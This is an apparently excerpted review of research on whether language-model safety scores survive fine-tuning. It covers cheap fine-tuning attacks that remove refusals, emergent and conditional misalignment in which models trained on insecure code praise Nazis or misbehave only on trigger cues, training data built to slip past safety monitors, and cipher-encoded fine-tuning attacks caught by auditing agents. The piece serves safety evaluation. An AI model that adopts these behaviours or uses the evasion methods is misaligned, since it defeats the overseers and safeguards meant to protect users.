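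Casper and colleagues estimate that even fine-tuning attacks with thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable harmful training data might be a bigger obstacle, but they say nobody knows how big. They find it more promising to filter hazardous material out of the data before the model first learns from it. Some models trained this way have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, presumably because there was little hidden knowledge to recover. But such a model can still answer dangerous questions if the user supplies a textbook or paper that contains the answer.

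Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences built to withstand fine-tuning can fail against simpler manipulations that involve no training.

Zloczower and colleagues recommend that developers of defences report harmfulness and general ability throughout an attack, alongside the same curves for an unprotected model. This would show how much training a defence withstood and how much general ability was lost. Few developers of leading open-weight models publish even one such result. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported malicious fine-tuning tests done before release.

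## Does a model's safety score survive ordinary fine-tuning?

Ordinary fine-tuning usually makes a model comply with more harmful requests, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. The size of the change varies so much between models, tasks and repeated runs that a developer can't reliably predict it from the original model's score. However, some of the original model's specific weaknesses carry over.

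### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had both been trained to refuse harmful requests. They then sent the models 330 such requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers were.

Qi and colleagues jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. More important for ordinary users, fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers, also weakened refusals in both models tested, though less severely. The researchers suggest that a model may forget its safety training during further training, or that training it to be more helpful may work against its training to avoid harm.

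In a policy brief, Stanford's AI institute, HAI, considers how this affects the idea that a model with working guardrails shouldn't count as high-risk. It describes customer fine-tuning as "fundamentally at odds" with those guardrails.

### Identical runs with different results

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the damage to safety varies when someone repeats the same fine-tuning job. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, excluding safety-related questions. Each run made five passes through the data, and they saved a copy of the model after each pass. They did every run five times, changing only the random seed, which sets chance details such as the order of the examples. This and a second experiment produced 150 saved models. They sent each model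 440 harmful requests and measured the share it fulfilled.

Harmfulness rose for both models on both datasets, so the direction of the change was predictable, but the amount was less so. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap may come from the test, since testing a single model five times also gave different scores.

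This variation limits any forecast based on a trial run. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation σ, and a developer averages k trial runs to predict the score of a customer's run, the error has a standard deviation of

σ · √(1 + 1/k).

The 1 under the square root accounts for chance variation in the customer's own run. In the extreme case above, a spread of 0.09 across five runs suggests a σ of about 0.04. A forecast from one trial run would then have a 95% margin of roughly ±0.11, and four more runs would narrow it only to ±0.09. Repeating runs helps more when a developer compares the average safety of two training methods. The margin on the difference falls from ±0.11 with one run of each method to ±0.05 with five.

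Fraser and colleagues note that researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the cost, but *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026), which proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning, reports two runs of the same setup. The harmfulness score before the attack was 24 in one run and 32 in the other, a gap about as large as several of the differences between the methods being compared. The refusal rate after the attack was 20% in one run and 40% in the other, but the two runs differed by only two answers.

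To find the cause of the damage, Fraser and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. The training method was the same, but the model was much less harmful than after training on the original answers. After one pass through the Dolly questions, it was safer than before training. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from content or formatting that is new to the model. A test of the original model can't measure this because the customer chooses the data later, so some researchers try to forecast the damage from the training examples instead.

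### Models that start out equal

A safety score would still be useful if models with equal scores lost about the same amount of safety during fine-tuning. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) built several chat models from Llama-2-7B and gave each a different set of safety examples, which paired harmful requests with answers from Meta's own chat model. One set had the 5,000 examples most similar to the data later used for fine-tuning, another had the 5,000 least similar, and a third had 5,000 chosen at random. They measured similarity by comparing a model's internal representations of the examples.

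The table shows the percentage of answers that an automated judge flagged as harmful before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a collection of summarized chats. For the most and least similar sets, the first figure is an average because the researchers chose different examples for each fine-tuning task.

| Safety examples | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
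| 1,000, random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 5,000, most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| 5,000, random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| 5,000, least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% | 35.7% |
| All 7,700 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

The three models with 5,000 safety examples started out almost equal and finished five points apart after fine-tuning on Alpaca and about three points apart after SAMSum. The order matches the researchers' prediction that similarity makes safeguards more fragile, but the evidence is weak. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 requests, where chance could easily produce a five-point gap, and a different random seed might add more. When the researchers fine-tuned the same kinds of model on 100 harmful examples, the one with the least similar set ended up the most harmful of the three, contrary to the prediction. The paper's headline gap of 10.33 points doesn't come from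 the plain comparison in the table. Gaps of that size appear when the researchers add a defence during fine-tuning, and in a larger model whose versions didn't start out equal.

In the table, a model that gave harmful answers 7% of the time could give them about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on harmless data, so a low initial rate didn't guarantee a low rate afterwards. But the original score was some guide to how models would rank after fine-tuning, because those trained on more safety examples did better at first and mostly still did better afterwards. The gap between models trained with none of the safety examples and those trained with all of them did shrink, from 60 points to 23 after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

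*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) summarises a clearer case of hidden differences, from Lu and colleagues (2026). They took versions of one model that differed only in the final data used in their initial training. The versions refused similarly after a first round of fine-tuning, but their refusals diverged after identical further training.

### Do safety rankings survive?

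Someone choosing a model to build on may need to know only which one will be safer after fine-tuning. If models A and B have scores s_A and s_B, and fine-tuning changes those scores by d_A and d_B, the gap between them afterwards is

(s_A − s_B) + (d_A − d_B).

Models keep their safety ranking after fine-tuning unless their scores change by different enough amounts to cancel the original gap. Two 2026 papers on repairing fine-tuned models contain enough data to check how often the ranking changes. Neither compares rankings, so I calculated the counts below from their published figures.

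In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models separately on four routine tasks: sorting news stories, judging the tone of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. The average attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests rose from 32.2% to 39.9%, and the rate increased in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

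| Model | Attack success before | After, average of four tasks | After film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 50.6% |

Comparing each of the ten pairs of models after each of the four fine-tuning tasks gives 40 comparisons. The model that was safer before fine-tuning was still safer afterwards in 32 of them, compared with 20 expected by chance. Half of those 32 involve GLM-4-9B, which was the safest of the five models at the start and after every task. Among the other four models, the original order held in 16 of 24 comparisons. Qwen3-1.7B went from second safest to least safe after training on film reviews.

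Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, found larger and more uneven changes. They measured how often four models refused harmful requests, averaged over seven tests, before and after one pass through harmless training data. The average refusal rate fell in 15 of 16 combinations of model and training subject and stayed the same in the other. The table covers the three subjects on which they trained all four models. Higher figures are safer.

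| Model | Refusals before | After maths | After code | After general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 77.5% | 51.1% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | 72.5% | 13.6% | 33.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 47.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | 60.9% | 65.2% | 34.4% |

Maths training left the ranking unchanged. After code training, only two of the six pairs of models kept their order. Llama-3.2-3B fell from second place to last, while Qwen3-4B rose from last to first because its score hardly changed. After training on general instructions, three of the six pairs kept their order, as chance would predict. The researchers trained only the two Llama models on medical and legal data, and their order reversed after one of these and held after the other. Across all five kinds of training, the original ranking held in 12 of 20 pairwise comparisons.

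The original scores in this study span 15 points, while the drops from code training range from 0.3 to 64.5 points, so it isn't surprising that the ranking did not hold. Each result comes from a single run. The variation that Fraser and colleagues found could explain a gap as small as the half-point between Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B after training on general instructions, but it is much too small to explain a fall from 78% to 14%.

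### Fine-tuned models that people share

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) looked at models that other people had fine-tuned and shared on Hugging Face, a website for AI models, whereas the researchers in those earlier experiments chose the training data themselves. The main sample includes 11 fine-tuned versions of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Eight were less safe than the original model and three were safer. On a 100-point safety scale, the changes ranged from 14 points worse to 18 points better.

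All fine-tuned versions of a model share the same original safety score, so that score can't explain the differences between them, which were as large as 32 points for Qwen3-1.7B. A version's stated purpose was also a poor predictor of its safety. A version of Llama whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals was only 2 points less safe than the original, while a coding version of Qwen3 was 13 points less safe. Han and Takahashi also measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each model's internal signal for refusing, but this shift was only weakly related to the overall fall in the model's scores for safety, hacking misuse, unnecessary refusals and general ability.

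The Qwen3 version trained to call software functions became 18 points safer but did 30 points worse on a test of unnecessary refusals, so part of its apparent gain may come from refusing more of everything. The sample can't show what share of all public fine-tunes are less safe than their originals, because Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones.

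In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) studied 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and also found large changes in both directions. Models often improved on one safety test and got worse on another. Seth and colleagues got very different results from two tests of the same model. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but 22.1% of those in AdvBench. Khan and colleagues conclude that developers and regulators should test the fine-tuned model in the setting where people will use it, rather than rely on tests of the base model.

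Results for medical models are similarly mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several public medical models with the general models they were built on and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

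Fine-tuning on mundane data can seriously weaken a model's safety. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes chat models trained on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking service's customer support. Their average rate of strong refusals to harmful requests fell from 42.6% to single digits, and safety declined most when the messages contained personal information.

A general safety test can also miss damage in the area where people will use the model. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate for harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. In adversarial tests of fair lending, however, the share of answers that showed bias, for example by citing an applicant's sex or religion to justify a decision, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 24 prompts, in which case the number of biased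 answers rose from 16 to 23. The model already did badly on fair lending before fine-tuning, despite its high general safety score.

The person doing the fine-tuning can repair some of the damage. Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which cut its refusals on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. Blending some of its weights with those of a safer version took about four seconds and raised the refusal rate to 72.0%, without lowering its score on medical exam questions. Wang and colleagues' repair method brought the average attack success rate down to 28.4%, below the original 32.2%. Anyone making a forecast before release would therefore also have to guess whether customers will make such repairs.

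### Weaknesses that carry over

Specific weaknesses can be more predictable than overall scores. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, found that attacks developed on a pretrained model worked better against its fine-tuned versions than attacks developed on unrelated models did. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites work by Hughes and colleagues (2025) in which the prompts hardest to jailbreak on one model also tended to be the hardest on unrelated models, though less so for a model with added defences.

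Red-teaming the original model can therefore give useful warnings to people who build on it. If a jailbreak works on the original, they should assume it may work on their version until they have tested it. A jailbreak's failure on the original is a much less reliable guide to their version, because fine-tuning even on harmless data, such as film reviews or booking messages, can weaken the refusal that stopped it.

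## Can training data predict the fine-tuning failures that prompt tests miss?

Training data can give some warning of failures that no test of the original model could reveal. The best forecasting method here uses this data and does clearly better than chance, while the original model's test score doesn't help with the same task. But the forecasts are too inaccurate to replace tests of the fine-tuned model, and those tests can also miss failures if the testers don't know what was in the training data.

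### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the answers didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a way to make quick money when asked about things unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples. Unlike a model that has only stopped refusing, an emergently misaligned model can give harmful answers to innocent questions.

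How often this happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls for the experiment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests.

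All three versions started from the same model, so testing that model could not have shown how they would differ. Their outcomes diverged because of the training data, which in the teaching control differed only in the wording of the requests.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove a more general limit. Two models can give identical answers to every possible input and still respond differently to the same training step. A toy model that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ shows why. Only the product w₁w₂ affects its answers, but a training step changes the weights to

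w₁ − s·w₂ and w₂ − s·w₁,

where s depends on the training example and the size of the step. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same answers as weights of 10 and 0.1. If s is 0.01, one step reduces the product from 1 to 0.98 in the model with equal weights, and from 1 to 0 in the other.

Bakman and colleagues use the same idea to show that no test of a model's answers, however long, can guarantee good behaviour after even one step of harmless training. They also built language models that passed standard safety tests and then misbehaved after one such step. These models were trained to fail this way, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models are this fragile.

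### What makes emergent misalignment more likely

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models and collected over a million answers. They also trained each model on secure code, and counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. This comparison separates the effect of the flawed code from the general loss of safety that even harmless fine-tuning can cause.

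GPT-4o became misaligned again, but of the 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) did so in both training runs. Three others became misaligned in one run. Larger models were more susceptible overall, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment.

Small models can also develop emergent misalignment, because the type of data matters as well as model size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues (2025) in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but showed it at a rate of about 42% after training on medical data.

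The models with the best alignment scores before fine-tuning tended to deteriorate most, so a good initial score was not a sign of resilience. This may be partly because a model with a high score has more room to decline. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that the pattern may reflect sensitivity to fine-tuning in general.

Misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. The researchers saved a copy of each model every few steps and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. That copy had learned at least 90% of the task in five of the seven runs with misalignment, and 75% and 87% in the other two. They couldn't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the original value removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

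Stopping early takes little effort, but a developer can't choose the stopping point in advance. The last safe copy of Qwen3-235B came at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. A copy that looks safe may also have hidden problems. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

### Models that misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data

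Dubiński and colleagues found that several ways of reducing emergent misalignment can hide it instead. The fine-tuned model then passes general tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training data, a pattern they call conditional misalignment.

One experiment fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The models then answered general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The instruction is harmless, but it makes the prompt look more like the coding data. The table includes two other experiments, one with further training on helpful conversations and one with the teaching data from the original study.

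| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned answers, plain questions | With a cue from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
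| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The last row shows that the original teaching control looked safe because the test questions didn't mention teaching. The effect varied by model, though. GPT-4o trained on the same data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the teaching cue.

The cue can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

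Another common remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behaviour seem requested, in the hope that the model won't adopt it more generally. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to data that teaches GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Hitler would. Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler when tested without an instruction, but they almost always did when given the training instruction. Many also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

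Even training data that contains only good answers can lead a model to give misaligned answers on the subject it covers. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of privacy questions after training on well-behaved answers about privacy. After training on safety instead, it gave misaligned answers to 13% of the same questions.

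A tester who has the training data can look for these failures by writing prompts that share its topics, format and wording. Without the data, the tester has to guess which of many harmless details might trigger them.

### Measuring what fine-tuning changed

Most studies of emergent misalignment report one overall rate from a few dozen questions or fewer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, with 3,202 test items. It compares each fine-tuned model with the model it came from on the same prompts. For nearly every harmful dataset, the researchers also trained a control model on the same requests with good answers.

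For each behaviour, they calculate

rate = misaligned answers / coherent answers that received a score,

then measure how much the rate changed during fine-tuning, adjusting for how much room it had to rise. Leaving out incoherent answers helps to separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

Across eight open-weight models and 13 datasets, models with almost the same overall misalignment rate often differed in which behaviours had worsened. A developer relying on a single score could therefore treat a model that deceives users and one that produces abusive text as equally suitable for the same job.

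EMERGE is designed to measure how far misbehaviour has spread, so it excludes test items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. It could therefore miss conditional misalignment that depends on that subject. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset, so their results don't show how much the changes would vary between runs.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency towards evil. Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed using these vectors to spot problematic training data before fine-tuning. *Persona Matters* (2026) gives a typical recipe:

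1. Write instructions that encourage the trait and others that encourage its opposite, with five versions of each.
2. Have the model answer the same 20 questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Record the model's activations and average them over the words of each answer.
4. Subtract the average for the opposite trait from the average for the trait. The difference is the persona vector.

To score a training example, the developer compares the answer in the data with the one the model would have given by itself. If v is the persona vector, x the request, y the training answer, y′ the model's own answer and a the activations, then

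score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

A high score means the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's usual answer does. Subtracting the usual answer matters because training a sycophantic model on equally sycophantic text would barely change it.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen's team found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the corresponding trait. But a developer can measure that movement only after training, so scores calculated from the data beforehand are closer to a forecast.

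Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested such scores in *Concept Influence* on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining the model substantially reduced the unwanted trait, while training only on the highest-scoring examples made it stronger. Their own method, which also estimates how each example would change the model's weights, did best on all four datasets. The persona-vector score often did about as well as older methods of tracing behaviour to training data, and it took 142 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of about 1,160.

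These tests show that the scores can rank examples within a mixed dataset. But a developer deciding whether to train on the dataset wants to know how misaligned the model will become, which the tests don't show.

### Scoring the risk of individual examples

Two other 2026 methods look for examples that weaken refusals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, work with the model's weights. They find a "danger direction" by training a copy of the model on harmful answers and a "safety direction" by training another copy on safe ones. An example's score is

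risk = movement in the danger direction − movement in the safety direction,

where the movement is what one training step on that example would cause.

Adding up such scores may not forecast the damage accurately, because the same amount of movement in the danger direction can do much more harm late in training than early on. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 everyday instructions, its weights at first moved quickly in that direction, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then fell below 1 even though the movement had slowed.

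In *DataShield*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to score training examples in a way that would work for models other than those used to calculate the scores. They used three models to identify activation patterns typical of safe and unsafe answers, then scored each example by how much more closely it matched the unsafe patterns than the safe ones. They removed the riskiest examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and fine-tuned four other models on the rest.

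On Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful requests, the attack success rate for Phi-3-medium was 62.0% after fine-tuning on all the data, 59.1% after fine-tuning without a random subset, and 17.2% after fine-tuning without the examples DataShield picked. For Gemma-3-12B, the rates were 24.2%, 22.1% and 8.8%. General usefulness hardly changed. Removing examples at random lowered the attack success rates only slightly, so training on less data explains little of the improvement.

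### Forecasting the effect of a whole dataset

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict how training data would change a model's behaviour without training the model. They averaged the model's internal representations of the training examples, added the average to its activations while it answered test questions, and measured how its answers changed. Some datasets were designed to make a model favour a particular thing, though people and language models had removed any visible reference to it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each of these things as its favourite.

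| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast got the direction right in three of the four cases, but it missed nearly all of the change for Reagan and predicted a rise for New York instead of the steep fall that occurred. It also correctly predicted that each of four datasets would make the model less safe, but when ranking them by damage, it put only two of the six pairs in the right order. The researchers tried several strengths for the added signal and reported the best result. A developer who didn't yet know the outcome might be unable to tell which strength to use.

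The largest test of forecasting failures from training data is *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark has over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure, such as deception, compared with harmless fine-tuning. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. The researchers built their forecaster using the weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, with datasets it hadn't seen.

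The forecaster combines four pieces of information:

- how often that kind of failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the data pushes a model towards it, as judged by a language model that reads a sample
- how strongly the data pushes towards any kind of misbehaviour
- how often the original model already fails in that way

The accuracy measure was AUROC, the chance that the forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the failure increased than to one in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The forecaster scored 0.80, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for leading language models that simply read the question and some of the data. The original model's failure rate on prompt tests, used alone, scored 0.41, so in this benchmark testing the original model did not help predict which failures fine-tuning would increase. Which dataset was used mattered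 more than the model or the kind of failure.

A forecaster with an AUROC of 0.80 still makes many mistakes. This one was right 69.7% of the time on a version of the test with equal numbers of increases and non-increases in the failure. In the original test, the failure increased in about 22% of cases. If the forecaster were equally accurate on increases and non-increases, only about 40% of its warnings in that test would be correct. The forecaster also relies almost entirely on how strongly the data pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind, so it may be better at identifying bad datasets than at predicting which failure will follow.

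Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model does in conversation. They used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, and models trained on the rest usually chose fewer misaligned options. In longer conversations generated by Petri, the testing tool described earlier, misaligned behaviour rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without it, but the margins of error overlapped.

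### Harmless-looking data

Data screening works best when the problem is visible in the text. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to maths problems, trivia, and questions about cooking and sports. None of the answers was harmful in itself. As the maths answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The model's disbelief in the answers before training predicted the misalignment well. Correlations were above 0.8 in each subject on one set of test questions, though each subject had only five levels of wrongness.

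They then taught the model false versions of 12 news events in two ways. One dataset contained instructions to assert the false version, and the other described a world in which it was true. The instructions caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these datasets. Persona vectors detected that the data was false, but the scores for both versions were similar, so they didn't predict which would cause more misalignment.

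Someone can also design training data to get past a filter. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an AI model given enough attempts can write data that passes a safety monitor and still makes a small model misaligned.

### Comparing the model before and after

A fine-tuning provider can examine the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model before a customer uses it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) automated this check in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. Their auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4, reads training examples, questions both models, runs tests and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

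One attack fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The model still seemed safe when prompted in ordinary English. The auditor worked out the cipher from three training examples, used it to ask both the original and fine-tuned models how to make a bomb, and decoded the answers. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one gave instructions.

The researchers ran 20 audits on each of eight malicious and five harmless fine-tuned models. The table shows how often the auditor detected the malicious models when it wrongly flagged 1% of audits of the harmless ones.

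| What the auditor could do | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Question both models | 1.4% |
| Run a standard test with harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Question both models, read the data and adapt the test to it | 47.7% |
| Use all the tools, including data summaries and code | 56.2% |

Questioning the models worked poorly by itself because the auditor didn't know what to ask. The training data showed the auditor the cipher or other trigger, and it could do the same for conditional misalignment.

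The 56.2% figure depends heavily on allowing a single false alarm, which is all that a 1% false-alarm rate permits in 100 audits of harmless models. With none allowed, the detection rate with all the tools fell to 6.2%, while the auditor that questioned the models, read the data and adapted the test still detected 45.3%. Five harmless models are also too few to represent everything that customers might train. Some of the false alarms may have been partly justified, since harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards.

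Even if the auditor's true false-alarm rate were 1%, its false alarms could far outnumber the malicious jobs it caught. If 10 of every 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, it would catch about six of them and wrongly flag about 100 legitimate ones. A provider could use the auditor to choose which jobs people should review, but blocking every flagged job would mean rejecting many legitimate customers.

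## How well do release tests of open-weight models match what people then do with them?

Most developers of open-weight models report tests only of the version they release, although anyone who downloads the weights can change them. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI also fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous a skilled, well-funded attacker could make it. Surveys of public websites mostly find hobbyists removing refusals from small models and other people building chatbots on the results. These surveys can't confirm or refute OpenAI's forecast, because they count models and applications and don't measure what a modified gpt-oss can do.

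### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Such an attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could afford a lot of further training. The researchers trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models, mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training reinforces the ones that score well.

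They trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general scientific ability. They also trained it to be more capable in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and a mix of public and internal datasets, including exercises in finding errors in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they gave it 264 competition puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program or cipher to find a hidden piece of text.

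The researchers compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means a model could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals as a stand-in for what an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting up a task.

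### Large gains in biology, small gains in hacking

One biology test, Gryphon Free Response, requires long written answers about creating biological threats. The released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The rival open models also refused, so the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers from them.

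| Biology test | What it measures | Tuned gpt-oss against rival open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how, multiple choice | About level with Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published procedures | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
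| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Significantly higher | Lower |

The tuned model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures. In four more tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

Fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every time unless it received hints. The researchers also tried training on another model's successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts would help more. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional puzzles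 if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

The results for hacking and biology differ mainly because gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It had also already been trained extensively to use tools on long tasks. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from web browsing. The released model's score was therefore a fairly good forecast in hacking but a very poor one in biology, where refusals hid what the model could do.

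The study also weakens the case for filtering training data, a promising safeguard. OpenAI had removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To check the effect of the halving, the researchers removed refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had been trained on the full amount. The two models did about equally well in biology. Casper and colleagues contrast this with other studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, and suggest that the result may depend on how developers filter the data.

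### Was the added risk small?

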